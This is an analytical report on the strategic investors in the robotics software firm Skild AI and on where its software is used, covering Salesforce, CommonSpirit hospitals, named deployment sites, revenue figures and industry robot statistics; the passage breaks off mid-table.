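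A robot could fit into the same process. Suppose a sensor reports falling pressure in a data center's cooling system:

1. Agentforce reads the alert and creates a work order to check the pump.
2. Field Service searches for someone who can read a pressure gauge. Its list includes an inspection robot already in the building, and the nearest qualified technician is two hours away.
3. The system assigns the job to the robot and sends it the pump's location.
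4. The robot's control software gets it past a ladder in the corridor and points its camera at the gauge. This is the part Skild could supply.
5. The robot sends back a photograph and a reading. If the pressure is normal, Agentforce closes the order. If not, it books the technician and includes the photograph, so that the technician can bring the right part.

Most of these steps already exist in some form, though not with Skild. Salesforce's *Physical AI* describes a demonstration in which Slack, Agentforce and Field Service sent a Spot robot to check a pressure gauge and medical supplies. Salesforce has also connected security robots from Cobalt to its software at Salesforce Tower, its San Francisco headquarters. When a door alarm goes off, a robot goes to the door while Agentforce finds the technician on duty. If the door won't lock, the robot stays beside it until someone arrives.

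Salesforce reports that the robots cut the average time to resolve a door problem from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 1 minute 32 seconds, and that guards now handle 1% of these events instead of all of them. This saves 40 guard hours a week at the tower. The company estimates that it could save 6,000 hours a month worldwide, which would require similar savings at about 35 buildings. The robots were to check for spills and missing fire extinguishers next.

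The tower is a real but narrow deployment. Salesforce calls itself "customer zero", or the first user, of its robot software, and it has not named an outside customer that uses the complete system. Its other public robot is Henry, a humanoid that eWeek's *Salesforce’s Henry* describes as meeting people and responding to them. Henry is better evidence that Salesforce is good at demonstrations than that there is demand for humanoids. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) found that new AI software products dominated the company's annual conference in September 2026, so robots weren't the main news there either.

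IFS, the Salesforce competitor that bought Poka, has gone further toward selling this kind of dispatch. It has a formal partnership with Boston Dynamics to send Spot robots on service jobs, according to ERP Today's *IFS, Boston Dynamics Bring Physical AI to Field Operations*. This gives Salesforce a reason to develop its own version, whichever company supplies the software inside the robot.

Salesforce describes Agentforce as coordinating the work while the robot supplier provides the physical skills. That division would suit Skild well, but also its competitors. Salesforce would benefit from connecting as many kinds of robot as possible, and using Skild as its only supplier would limit how many customers it could serve.

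Salesforce's forecast is also less favorable to Skild than its investment might suggest. The company's futures team expected specialized robots for manufacturing and service to spread over the following three to five years. It thought general-purpose humanoids faced more obstacles, including batteries, cost and safety. Skild's model can control specialized robots too, but many of them, like Samsung's vacuum cleaners, hardly need it.

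### Salesforce's other robotics investments

Salesforce Ventures has backed companies with very different ideas about what robots should do. The dates below for Figure, Forterra and Mujin come from Massinvestor's deal database, *CVC Salesforce Ventures*. Its entries around January 2026 omit the Skild round, so it probably misses other investments too. Salesforce Ventures' *Dyna Robotics* confirms the Dyna holding.

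| Company | What it develops | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | General-purpose robot software | In the portfolio by January 2026 |
| Dyna Robotics | Robot arms and a general model to run them | $120 million, September 2025 |
| Figure AI | Humanoids and the model that runs them | $1 billion, September 2025 |
| Forterra | Self-driving vehicles, mainly for defense | $238 million, November 2025 |
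| Mujin | Software that controls warehouse and factory robots | $233 million, December 2025 |

The amounts are for whole rounds, not Salesforce's share. Salesforce Ventures also owns part of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and bought the robot maker Pollen Robotics. This portfolio could support a case for robots being used first in warehouses, restaurants, factories, homes or the army.

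### What the two stakes are worth as evidence

Every motive for investing could plausibly apply to Schneider. It could buy robots for its factories, offer them through its service technicians and AVEVA, or sell the controllers and safety equipment used around them. It could also be watching a technology that might compete with its own Lexium robots, or expect the shares to rise. If it plans to buy or resell robots, an order or agreement should eventually follow, but neither had appeared by early December.

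A desire to learn about robotics and earn a financial return would be enough to explain Salesforce's investment. Salesforce may also want to connect Skild's robots to Agentforce, but that wouldn't show which of its many thousands of customers would use them first. The only physical setting Salesforce controls is its offices, where it already uses Cobalt's robots.

Suppose we start by giving robots running Skild's software a 40% chance of doing regular work in electrical-equipment factories within a few years. If Schneider were 1.5 times as likely to invest when such work was coming as when it wasn't, its investment would raise that chance to 50%. If the ratio for Salesforce were 1.1, its investment would raise the chance from 40% to only 42%. These ratios are guesses, but a much higher one for Salesforce would be hard to justify, because its fund has backed more than 700 companies.

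Schneider's stake is some evidence that Skild-controlled robots will be used early in factories that make electrical equipment. It is slightly weaker evidence for inspection in data centers, where Schneider's fixed sensors could be used instead. A resale agreement with AVEVA or a paid trial on a switchgear line would be much stronger evidence. For Salesforce, the equivalent would be a named customer using Agentforce to send Skild-controlled robots to a particular kind of site.

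## CommonSpirit: what a hospital system could want from robots

CommonSpirit Health is a Catholic nonprofit with about 2,400 care sites, including 137 hospitals, in 24 American states. Hospital staff push carts, restock shelves, clean rooms and lift patients, so CommonSpirit has a more obvious use for robots than Salesforce does.

### A large payroll and growing losses

CommonSpirit employs about 160,000 people. Salaries and benefits made up half of its expenses in the year to June 2025 ($20.1 billion of $40.3 billion), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CommonSpirit narrows operating loss to $225M in fiscal 2025*.

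Its finances have worsened since then. CommonSpirit Health's *Unaudited Quarterly Report* (2026) shows an operating loss of $1.2 billion for the nine months to March 2026, before one-off charges. Some of that loss reflects a delay in federal approval of a California program that pays hospitals extra. Adjusted for the delay, the loss was $743 million, up from $282 million in the same months a year earlier.

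These losses give CommonSpirit a reason to save labor, but they also leave less money for experiments. Its recovery plan, Project ImpACT, is meant to speed up results within 12 to 18 months, which is little time to get results from a kind of robot that few hospitals have tried. *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that nearly half of American hospitals and health systems were losing money. CommonSpirit could still afford a trial, since it held $17.2 billion in unrestricted cash and investments in March.

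CommonSpirit's savings from automation have so far come from software. The day before Skild's announcement, chief executive Wright Lassiter told investors that the system was using 242 AI tools and that AI and automation were worth $100 million a year to CommonSpirit. His examples included writing up doctors' notes and handling patients' calls. He also expected AI to reduce the number of employees. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, an account of the talk, mentions no physical robots.

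### Which part of CommonSpirit bought the shares

Skild's announcements name "CommonSpirit" as an investor without identifying which part of the organization invested. CommonSpirit may want to use the robots if its venture arm bought the shares, but an investment from its financial reserves would be almost no evidence of its plans for hospitals.

CommonSpirit Health's venture arm, CommonSpirit Ventures, has a $250 million fund. *Welcome to CommonSpirit Ventures* lists automation and efficient operations among its interests, and the quarterly report includes robotics in one of the health system's three innovation priorities. The fund also prefers to invest alongside lead investors it trusts, which would fit a round led by SoftBank.

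The reserves are much larger. GiveRadar's *Commonspirit Health Operating Investment Pool Llc* describes a separate company that holds and invests CommonSpirit's operating capital. Milken Institute's *Alyssa Rieder*, a profile of the chief investment officer, values the whole investment program at more than $40 billion, including retirement and insurance money. According to a CommonSpirit job advertisement, the staff who manage its private equity also handle co-investments, in which an investor buys into a company alongside a fund. They could have bought Skild shares simply because they expected the price to rise.

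CommonSpirit's venture arm is perhaps slightly more likely to have bought the shares, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Skild called CommonSpirit a strategic investor, which slightly favors the venture arm. The venture arm's web page doesn't mention Skild, but it may be out of date, since it counts 18 active companies and the May report counts 20. Venture and treasury staff also overlap. CommonSpirit Health's *CommonSpirit Ventures Team* includes Lisa Zuckerman, the senior vice president for treasury and strategic investing.

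Neither company has publicly explained the investment, and no pilot involving the two was public as of early December 2026. CommonSpirit has been more open about other startups. In February, CommonSpirit Health announced in *Midstream Health and CommonSpirit Launch AI Financial Platform* (2026) that it would use Midstream's software, and named its venture arm as an investor.

Some hospital investors back only companies whose products their own hospitals will use. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Bon Secours Mercy Health became a leader in digital investing* describes one such investor, a venture arm that puts $5 million to $10 million into digital startups. Its president, Jason Szczuka, complained that too many health systems invest first and then search unsuccessfully for a need. A stake bought under his rule would be good evidence of a coming deployment, but there is no sign that CommonSpirit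 applied a similar rule to Skild.

### Jobs that suit a robot, and jobs that don't

Hospital work ranges from pushing a cart down a corridor to washing a patient who is in pain. The table ranks some common jobs roughly from easiest to hardest for a robot.

| Job | What the robot must do | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying medicines, samples and supplies | Find its way, use elevators, keep its load locked | Robots do this in many hospitals |
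| Moving meal carts and dirty linen | Find its way with a heavy load | Robots do this, while people load and unload |
| Scrubbing corridor floors | Cover an area and avoid people | Several companies sell suitable machines |
| Disinfecting empty rooms with ultraviolet light | Position a lamp and switch off if someone enters | Hospitals use both robots and lamps that staff wheel in |
| Restocking supply rooms | Recognize and grasp thousands of different packages | People do nearly all of it |
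| Making beds and cleaning bathrooms | Handle cloth and reach awkward surfaces | People do it |
| Turning, lifting or washing patients | Apply force safely to a fragile person who may move | People do it, often with a mechanical hoist |

A robot doesn't need a general-purpose model for the first four jobs. Ultraviolet disinfection has unusually good evidence behind it. Anderson and colleagues (2017) ran a randomized trial at nine American hospitals, where staff cleaned rooms after patients with certain resistant infections had left. When staff used ultraviolet light after a standard disinfectant, later patients in those rooms picked up the same organisms about 30% less often. The machines can be very simple; in this trial, staff wheeled the lamps into place themselves.

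Nurses could use the most help with lifting. A widely used American guideline advises them to lift no more than 35 pounds of a patient's weight by hand, which rules out lifting almost any adult alone. Lifting patients is hard for a robot, because their weight shifts and a tube or drip can catch on the machine. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN introduced Robear, a 140-kilogram robot that could lift a person out of bed, but it remained a prototype. Hospitals can already lift patients with a hoist on a ceiling rail, which is cheaper than a robot.

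Skild's software would probably be most useful for restocking, because the packages vary too much for a conventional robot and no patient needs to be nearby.

CommonSpirit's best-documented robot is surgical. CommonSpirit Health's *CommonSpirit St. Francis Hospital Acquires Intuitive's da Vinci 5 Surgical System* describes a machine whose instruments a surgeon controls throughout the operation. The purchase shows that CommonSpirit will pay for expensive surgical equipment, but it is little evidence of whether its hospitals want robots that act on their own.

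### What delivery robots have achieved

The best-known recent delivery robot in American hospitals is Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* says it has an arm with a rubber grip and navigates with a camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Moxi is four feet tall, weighs 300 pounds and can work 22-hour shifts, according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*. It does not enter patients' rooms (Seattle Met, 2023).

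The Suburban Times' *MultiCare welcomes Moxi the robot at Puget Sound area hospitals* (2023) reports that four robots at MultiCare Deaconess Hospital in Spokane, Washington, spent 6,162 hours making 9,955 deliveries between 26 January and 15 May 2023. They saved staff an estimated 1,695 miles of walking. On average, each robot worked about 14 hours and made about 23 deliveries a day.

At three miles an hour, a person would need about 565 hours to walk 1,695 miles. The robots took nearly eleven hours to save each hour of walking. That may still be worthwhile, because a robot's time costs less than a nurse's and the nurse also avoids waiting for elevators or at the pharmacy counter. Counting only walking, each robot saved about 1.3 hours a day. If staff time costs $40 an hour (an invented figure), the robot would have to cost less than about $19,000 a year to pay for itself.

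Robinson (2024) reported a larger saving from a Diligent case study, in which Moxi robots saved nursing staff almost 9,500 hours over ten months at Edward Hospital and Elmhurst Hospital in Illinois. Diligent supplies the robots, so it had an interest in a high number, and the total depends on how long each errand would have taken a nurse. Diligent says the robot averages 20 to 26 minutes per task. Counting those minutes as nurses' time would greatly overstate the saving if a nurse could do the errand in five.

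Even on Diligent's figures, the effect on CommonSpirit would be small. The Illinois result is equivalent to saving about 5,700 hours per hospital per year. If all 137 CommonSpirit hospitals matched it, they would save about 780,000 hours, or 0.3% of the hours worked by CommonSpirit's staff, who are equivalent to about 140,000 full-time employees. At CommonSpirit's average pay, which includes clinicians' high pay, that time would be worth about $56 million a year before subtracting the cost of the robots, less than Lassiter's AI tools were already worth.

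CommonSpirit would also save money only if it employed fewer people or paid for less overtime. Catholic Health World quoted a hospital employee who said robots had taken over mundane tasks without replacing any co-workers. Robots that replace no one are easier for staff to accept, but they do less for a system trying to reduce its losses.

Whether staff accept a robot also depends on the ward. For *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed and interviewed staff at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. In the maternity wards, staff fitted the robot into their routine and often grew fond of it. In the medical wards, where patients were sicker, nurses resented the interruptions, and the robot broke down in busy, cluttered corridors. The study is old and covers one hospital, and newer robots navigate much better, but nurses in a busy ward still have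 little time for a machine that needs help.

Hospitals have continued to adopt Moxi. In *Improving patient care through robotic automation* (2025), Providence announced two of the robots at Saint John's Health Center in California, and Trinity Health, another Catholic system, has two at a hospital near Chicago. But in January 2026, the month of Skild's round, Serve Robotics agreed to buy Diligent, valuing its common stock at about $29 million. Skild's valuation was more than 480 times that. Diligent may have sold cheaply because it needed cash, but the price does not suggest that hospital delivery had become a large business after several years of regular work.

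### Getting around the building and keeping patients safe

Elevators are a common problem for hospital robots because the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards are often on different floors. One solution is to connect the robot to the elevator's control system, which requires the elevator company's cooperation and may cost a lot in an old building. A robot with an arm can press the buttons instead. Diligent told The Robot Report that its robots had made more than 125,000 elevator rides without human help. That is strong evidence that robots can use elevators on their own, but the figure doesn't include how often a robot missed the elevator or blocked a stretcher.

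Infection control limits where the robot can go. Its wheels and handles could carry microbes from one ward to the next, so suppliers use smooth surfaces that staff can wipe down. Keeping the robot out of patients' rooms also reduces the risk, but somebody must then carry the item the last few yards. Robots that move meal carts likewise bring them only to the patients' floor, and aides hand out the trays.

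Medicines need protection from theft and mix-ups. Moxi carries its load in a locked compartment that staff open with a radio-frequency badge. The badge also makes it possible to record who opened it.

Privacy is a bigger problem for Skild than for most robot suppliers because Skild wants recordings from working robots to train its model. A hospital robot's cameras will capture patients, visitors and sometimes computer screens. American health-privacy law treats a full-face photograph as identifying information, and a hospital can't simply give such images to a supplier for the supplier's own use. Skild could blur faces, process the images on the robot or leave hospital recordings out of training. Each option would make a hospital a less useful source of training data than a warehouse, where cameras mostly record boxes.

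Hackers can also target a connected robot. In 2022 the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the TUG, an older hospital delivery robot, that could have let an attacker steer it or look through its camera. Its maker, Aethon, fixed them. Hospitals have good reason to ask any supplier how it separates the robot from their other systems and how quickly it fixes flaws.

Liability is harder to fix with engineering. If a 300-pound robot knocks over a frail patient, the patient could plausibly sue the hospital, the robot's maker and the company that wrote the software. Suppliers limit the risk with low speeds, sensors that stop the robot and staff who can take over remotely. Contracts can divide the cost of a claim. With Skild, the software and the robot would often come from different companies, so the hospital would have to work out which was at fault. A learned model makes this harder because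 nobody wrote an instruction that caused the movement.

### When a robot becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. A robot that carries blood samples or linen generally falls outside this definition, but the same machine could fall within it if the maker sold it for one of those purposes.

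Patient hoists are medical devices, so a robot sold for lifting patients would very probably be one too. Disinfection robots can also count as medical devices. In 2023 the FDA authorized an ultraviolet robot from Xenex as a device for reducing microbes in empty hospital rooms. A robot that only mops the floor there would normally not need FDA authorization.

FDA regulation would be difficult for a supplier that updates its model often. The maker of a regulated device may need a new FDA review before significantly changing its software. Since 2024, FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices has explained how a maker can get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan must specify what will change and how the maker will test it, which is easier for a program that reads X-rays than for one that could learn any movement. Skild's simplest option is to stay with deliveries, storerooms and other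 work that doesn't involve patients' bodies.

### Are hospitals an early market for Skild?

Hospitals already use delivery robots, but most of these are specialized machines. The jobs that need more general software are difficult or done close to patients, so Skild's robots will probably reach hospitals later than factories and warehouses.

CommonSpirit's investment should change that view only slightly. In the earlier invented example, a hospital system's stake raised the chance of robots doing regular hospital work within a few years from 10% to 18%, assuming the purchase was strategic. If there is a 60% chance that the venture arm bought the shares, and a purchase from the reserves would leave the forecast at 10%, the forecast rises to only about 15%.

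CommonSpirit could also use Skild's software for robots in its storerooms, away from the wards. It spent $5.0 billion on supplies in the nine months to March 2026, and people have to unpack, sort and shelve those goods before nurses can use them. This work is much closer to a warehouse's than to the rest of a hospital's. A central storeroom has wide aisles, no patients and far fewer privacy problems, so it would be the sensible place to start if CommonSpirit runs a pilot with Skild.

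## Where Skild's software has been put to work

Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, published in September 2026, reports annual revenue of more than $100 million and over 60 paying customers. In January, the company had reported about $30 million, and Arise TV put the number of customers at "more than eight". No public record links any of Skild's paying customers to CommonSpirit's hospitals.

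### What the revenue figures cover

The $100 million is run-rate revenue, so Skild could reach it by taking in about $8.3 million in one month. Skild also called it "ARR", which usually means annual recurring revenue, from subscriptions and other contracts that continue until a customer cancels. But a run rate can include one-time payments for equipment or installation, and Skild hasn't published accounts that would show how much of the revenue is recurring.

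Some of Skild's revenue is probably not payment for software alone. Popa reported that Skild's software was running on hundreds of robots. The revenue would come to about $111,000 a year per robot if there were 900 robots, or about $333,000 if there were 300. But NVIDIA advertises that the software works on robots costing $4,000 to $15,000, and few customers would pay $111,000 a year for software on such a cheap machine. NVIDIA compares these robots with customized systems that cost over $250,000, and a complete installation priced somewhat below that would fit Skild's revenue better. Customers may also be paying Skild to develop uses that aren't running yet.

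Skild disclosed the sources of only a small part of its revenue. "Mobility" accounts for 10%, or about $10 million a year, and products from Fetch, the warehouse robot business it bought in the spring, account for 4%. Skild didn't define mobility, but it probably means moving a robot from place to place, as in inspection and security patrols, rather than handling objects. If so, the robot dogs that the public is most likely to notice bring in little of Skild's revenue, most of which comes from robots that handle objects.

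The remaining 86% (90% if Skild counts Fetch's wheeled robots as mobility) could come from many kinds of work. Skild says customers use its software for deliveries, inspection, security and food preparation, and in warehouses, factories and data centers. Because the list mixes jobs with places, one robot could count under several headings. Skild gave no revenue for any of them, and one large customer could account for half the total.

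Skild's customer numbers grew faster than its revenue. It went from eight customers to 60 while revenue rose from $30 million to $100 million, so average annual revenue per customer fell from nearly $4 million to less than $1.7 million. Smaller companies may have signed up, which would be a healthy sign. But Fetch already had customers when Skild bought it, and Skild hasn't said whether the 60 include them. As a hypothetical example, if 30 had come with Fetch, they would be paying about $130,000 each, and Skild would have found only 22 new customers on its own. The purchase could therefore explain much of the growth in customers, though it explains little of the growth in revenue.

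The word "customer" may also overstate some of these relationships. NVIDIA wrote of "more than 60 deployment partnerships", and some of those companies may be paying only for a pilot.

### When did the first deployment take place?

Skild reached $100 million "ten months after our first commercial deployment", which puts that deployment in about November 2025. The revenue reported for 2025 is hard to reconcile with a start that late in the year.

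The Next Web reported, after interviewing Gupta, that Skild earned its $30 million in just under six months. If so, the money began to come in around July. Reuters' *Amazon-backed Skild AI unveils general-purpose AI model for multi-purpose robots* (2025) dates the launch of the Skild Brain to 29 July, when Skild was showing videos of robots sorting dishes and climbing stairs. The first commercial deployment came more than three months later.

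These dates would be consistent if the $30 million was a run rate, as SiliconANGLE assumed, in which case Skild was earning about $2.5 million a month by the end of December. They would also be consistent if customers paid for pilots and engineering starting in the summer, and Skild counts only regular work as a commercial deployment. The second explanation fits Gupta's account better, but it would mean that most of the 2025 revenue came from trials.

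The estimate of Skild's growth also depends on what the $30 million measured. If it was a run rate, revenue more than tripled between December and September. If Skild earned it in under six months, the company was already taking in over $60 million a year, and revenue has grown less than 70% since then.

### The named sites

Skild and its partners have identified only a few of the places where its robots work. The table gives the status of each as of autumn 2026.

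| Site or partner | The robots' job | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's line for NVIDIA servers, Houston | Fitting metal bars and driving screws | Installation under way; the S1 version is planned for 2027 |
| Sumitomo Wiring Systems | Steps in making wire harnesses | Plan |
| Mitsui & Co., Japan | Work in commercial kitchens | Pilot |
| LaGuardia Airport, New York | Checking air quality and trash cans | Pilot |
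| Pittsburgh International Airport | Not disclosed | In use, according to Gupta; stage unclear |
| Cafés in Tokyo | Not disclosed | In use, according to Gupta; stage unclear |
| Warehouses and data centers in the United States | Not described by site | Deployment, according to Skild; no customers named |
| VinDynamics, Vietnam | Humanoid robots | Plan |

None of the named sites is clearly a deployment in the strict sense of robots doing regular work. The best evidence that such deployments exist is Skild's revenue, most of which comes from customers it hasn't named.

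### Server assembly in Houston

The Houston project is the best documented. Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026) describes busbar installation, which people on a Foxconn line were doing by hand. Two robot arms fit the busbar and a limit block (a temporary spacer), drive 16 screws in sequence, and then remove the block.

A single neural network controls the whole sequence. The job lasts several minutes, so the model has to keep track of which steps it has finished. Skild fine-tuned it on a small amount of robot data, and said the data needn't come from a real robot. In the company's video, the arms adjust the drill when something disturbs the setup. With a conventional program, an engineer would have to foresee each disturbance and write a response to it.

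Accounts of the project's progress differ. Skild AI said in its March press release that it was "planning to ship" the software. The same day, Sriram reported in *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* that the companies were calling the project "an early commercial deployment". The Next Web wrote in August that the software was already running on the lines, but in September Skild AI wrote "we are deploying", which suggests the work was unfinished.

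Gupta told Crow that Skild had tested S1 at the NVIDIA factory and that the upgraded technology should be ready to install in 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*). An older version of the model may well be doing some regular work in the meantime. The companies haven't published how many robots there are or how many servers they have helped to build, so outsiders can't tell whether the robots work on a full production line or at one busy station.

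Houston is also the only named site directly connected to a January investor, though Foxconn, which runs the line there, was not on the investor list.

### Wiring and kitchens in Japan

Sumitomo Wiring Systems makes wire harnesses, the bundles of cables and connectors that run through a car. Workers lay the wires out along a board, tape them together and push the ends into plugs. Much of this is still manual because wires bend and tangle, and each car model needs a different layout. Skild wrote that it was "working towards deploying" S1 on processes that people had considered impossible to automate. If this ambitious plan succeeds, it will be better evidence for general-purpose software than another robot that moves boxes, because conventional machines can't easily do harness assembly.

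The kitchen project is further along. Skild is piloting robots with S1 at Mitsui & Co., a trading company whose supply chains provide 1.4 million meals a day across Japan. Skild hasn't said how many kitchens are in the pilot or how many meals its robots have helped to make.

Gupta also told Crow that Skild's software was in use in Tokyo cafés. Popa reported that Pathak mentioned Japanese cafés too, but the company declined to name them. The cafés may be part of the Mitsui project or separate customers.

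Skild took a week to get a robot to cook its first egg, and another two months to make the robot reliable with different eggs in different setups. A commercial kitchen repeats a limited menu many times a day, so it has more reason than a household to pay for those two months of work.

### Robots in airports

Skild's customer at LaGuardia's Terminal B is ABM, a facilities company with more than 100,000 employees and over $8 billion in annual revenue. Arise TV reported in January that a client had deployed a Skild-powered robot at LaGuardia to monitor air quality. Six months later, ABM (2026) announced the launch of a "pilot program" there. Either the January robot was an earlier trial, or it was described as "deployed" too soon. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful with the six settings in which Skild said in January that it was deploying its technology.

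The four-legged, wheeled robot carries air sensors around the terminal. According to AviationPros' *Meet the new robot dog patrolling LaGuardia Airport*, it measures temperature, humidity, particles and gases such as nitrogen dioxide, which aircraft can release. It also alerts staff to overflowing trash cans and stops if someone comes too close. The two cleaning robots come from another company, CenoBots.

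ABM prefers a moving sensor because the air ducts are far overhead, and air near the ceiling can differ from the air that passengers breathe. But a few fixed sensors at head height could solve the same problem, probably for less money. To be worth its cost, the robot will have to do several jobs on each round, such as checking trash cans as well as the air.

ABM planned to decide after the pilot whether to keep the robots, buy more or take them to other airports. ABM also works in offices and factories, so a successful trial could bring Skild into many more buildings without help from a January investor.

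Gupta said Pittsburgh International Airport also has Skild's software. He didn't say what the robots do there or whether the airport pays for them.

These airport projects don't quite follow Skild's stated order, which puts factories and warehouses before public spaces. Its robots reached airports while Skild and its partners were still fitting out the Houston line. The task probably matters as much as the setting. Rolling through a crowd and taking measurements is easier than driving 16 screws, even though a factory is much more orderly than an airport.

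### Why Skild bought Zebra's warehouse robots

Zebra Technologies makes barcode scanners, label printers and handheld computers for warehouses and shops. It bought Fetch Robotics for $291 million in 2021, and in December 2025 it announced it was winding the business down. Zebra's *Interim / Quarterly Report 2026* (2026) shows that Skild completed its purchase of the business on 27 March 2026, nearly three weeks before the companies announced it.

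| What Zebra received | Value |
|---|---|
| Cash | $9 million |
| Shares in Skild | $9 million |
| Money held in escrow for a year, in case of claims | $2 million |
| Total | $20 million |

Skild paid about 7% of what Zebra had paid less than five years earlier. The price was 1.4% of the money Skild had just raised, so the purchase was a cheap way into warehouses that used little of its new funding.

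Skild wanted Fetch's staff and software as well as its robots. Fetch's Symmetry software assigns tasks to robots and to workers, who get instructions on Zebra wearable devices. A wheeled robot can carry the goods, but a person often still has to move items between containers. Skild AI described that transfer as a bottleneck and wants the Skild Brain to control robots that can do it. Bloomberg Law's *Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies’ Robotics Automation Unit* (2026) reported that Pathak's larger aim is to control large groups of robots and eventually run an entire warehouse.

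*Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that Skild plans to support the Fetch robots already in use, sell new ones and add the Skild Brain to them. Oitzman was unsure whether Skild would keep developing the wheeled robots, or how many staff had stayed after Zebra's December announcement. The Fetch robots that customers already own were designed to work without Skild's model, so Fetch's 4% of revenue isn't evidence that warehouses are using general-purpose software. But Skild can try its software with Fetch's customers, who already trust the robots.

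The sale also made Zebra a shareholder, with a stake about the size of the one Samsung reportedly bought in 2025. Zebra received the shares while leaving the warehouse robot business, so its stake doesn't necessarily mean it expected a boom in warehouse robots. It said the sale would let it concentrate on scanning, machine vision and AI for workers. But it took nearly half the price in shares, so it presumably thought they were worth holding.

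### Agreements with robot makers

In March 2026 Skild announced agreements with ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots. The last two are owned by the American company Teradyne. Universal Robots makes lighter arms that can work near people, and Mobile Industrial Robots makes wheeled carriers.

Pathak told Sriram that working with companies that already have hundreds of thousands of robots in use offers "a path to extreme scalability". The manufacturers could also bring the software to small companies that have never hired a robot programmer. Gupta expected small and medium-sized businesses to be among the main beneficiaries.

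Skild's agreements with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots are more specific than the one with Mobile Industrial Robots. Skild said it was working closely with the first two to build its software into their products, and both companies' leaders commented on the plan. It announced little about its work with Mobile Industrial Robots beyond the collaboration itself.

None of the three agreements has a published price, launch date or minimum number of robots. When Skild described its customers and projects in September, it didn't mention any of these manufacturers. The agreements are therefore plans for selling the software and don't yet show that anyone has bought it this way. SoftBank has been trying to buy ABB's robotics business, but neither ABB nor Teradyne was among Skild's January investors.

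Skild's agreement with VinDynamics is at an even earlier stage. VinDynamics is a humanoid developer that Vingroup, a Vietnamese conglomerate, set up in September 2025. In June, VinDynamics (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions without committing either side to a purchase. The companies will "explore opportunities" to put the Skild Brain in VinDynamics' humanoids and test them in real workplaces. They mentioned manufacturing, logistics, hospitality and commercial services, but didn't say which would come first.

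### Do the deployments match the backers?

The next table compares the businesses of seven January backers with the public record of Skild's work.

| Backer | Setting its business suggests | Public Skild deployment there |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Factories and warehouses | None at a SoftBank company |
| NVIDIA | Server assembly | Under way in Houston |
| Samsung | Electronics factories, later homes | None |
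| LG | Factories and warehouses of LG CNS's clients | None; LG CNS has had a partnership agreement since 2025 |
| Schneider Electric | Electrical-equipment factories and data centers | None with Schneider; Skild reports data-center work for unnamed customers |
| CommonSpirit | Hospitals | None |
| Salesforce | No single setting | None |

Skild, its partners and the press have named six organizations that are using, testing or preparing to use the software at particular sites: NVIDIA, Foxconn, Sumitomo Wiring Systems, Mitsui, ABM and Pittsburgh International Airport. Five of the six did not invest in the January round. VinDynamics and the three robot makers, which I count as partners rather than customers, didn't invest in it either.

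Most of Skild's customers are still anonymous, so other backers could be among them. But a backer has some reason to let Skild name it, because good publicity raises the value of its Skild shares. The other six are still silent after almost eleven months, which is mild evidence that none of them has a large Skild project.

The investments may still help predict who becomes a customer. One of the seven backers has a project under way, compared with five of the many thousands of other companies that could use robots. A backer is therefore much more likely than a randomly chosen manufacturer to work with Skild. But this rests on a single case, NVIDIA, which was already supplying Skild with computers and simulation software. The two might have worked together in Houston without the investment.

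The investor list is a worse guide to industries. Skild has named projects in car wiring, commercial kitchens and airports, but the seven investors included no carmaker, car-parts supplier, food company or airport operator. Skild has named no hospital projects, although CommonSpirit's presence on the list would suggest them.

### Where other companies' robots go

Overall robot sales provide a baseline for comparison because they show what a forecaster could have guessed without knowing who invested in Skild. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts industrial robots, which mostly work in factories, separately from professional service robots, which do jobs such as carrying goods, cleaning and serving food.

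| Type of robot or buyer | Number | Place and year |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed | more than 600,000 | World, 2025 |
| Professional service robots sold | almost 250,000 | World, 2025 |
| Service robots for transport and logistics | 117,000 | World, 2025 |
| Service robots for hospitality | more than 42,000 | World, 2024 |
| Industrial robots for the car industry | about 13,500 | United States, 2025 |
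| Industrial robots for food, metal and machinery, and electronics | about 3,000 each | United States, 2025 |

IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives the worldwide totals for 2025, and its *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives the logistics figure. Factories and the transport of goods together accounted for roughly 84% of the robots in the two categories. Someone who knew nothing about Skild's investors would have guessed from these figures alone that robots would be used first in factories and warehouses.

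The breakdown by industry matches the investor list less well. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* reports that the car industry accounted for over a third of the roughly 38,000 robots installed in the United States, far more than electronics. A forecaster looking at Samsung, LG and NVIDIA among the investors would expect electronics to be prominent. Robot installations in the American food industry rose 30%, but none of the seven backers makes food.

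Service robots are a closer match for Skild's work in airports and cafés. Hospitality was their second-largest use in 2024, but sales of hospitality robots fell 11% that year, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. Sales of transport and logistics robots grew 14%. Skild's café work is in a market that already buys many robots but was not growing when Skild entered it.

These statistics are limited as a forecast because they mostly count machines doing work that conventional programs can already handle. Car plants buy many robots for welding, where Skild has little to add. In IFR's figures for 2022, nearly half of new industrial robots were for handling, about one in six for welding and about one in nine for assembly. Handling and assembly suit Skild's software better, particularly where the parts vary. Few robots are sold for wire harness work today, which is why Sumitomo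 Wiring Systems might want something new.

### The first customers of three rivals

If investors determine where a robot company's technology is used first, companies with different investors should start in different settings. Field AI, Physical Intelligence and Agility Robotics allow a rough comparison.

| Company | Some investors absent from Skild's January list | Early customers or uses |
|---|---|---|
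| Field AI | Temasek, Khosla Ventures, Intel Capital | Inspection of construction and industrial sites |
| Physical Intelligence | OpenAI, Thrive Capital, Lux Capital | Packing online orders, folding laundry |
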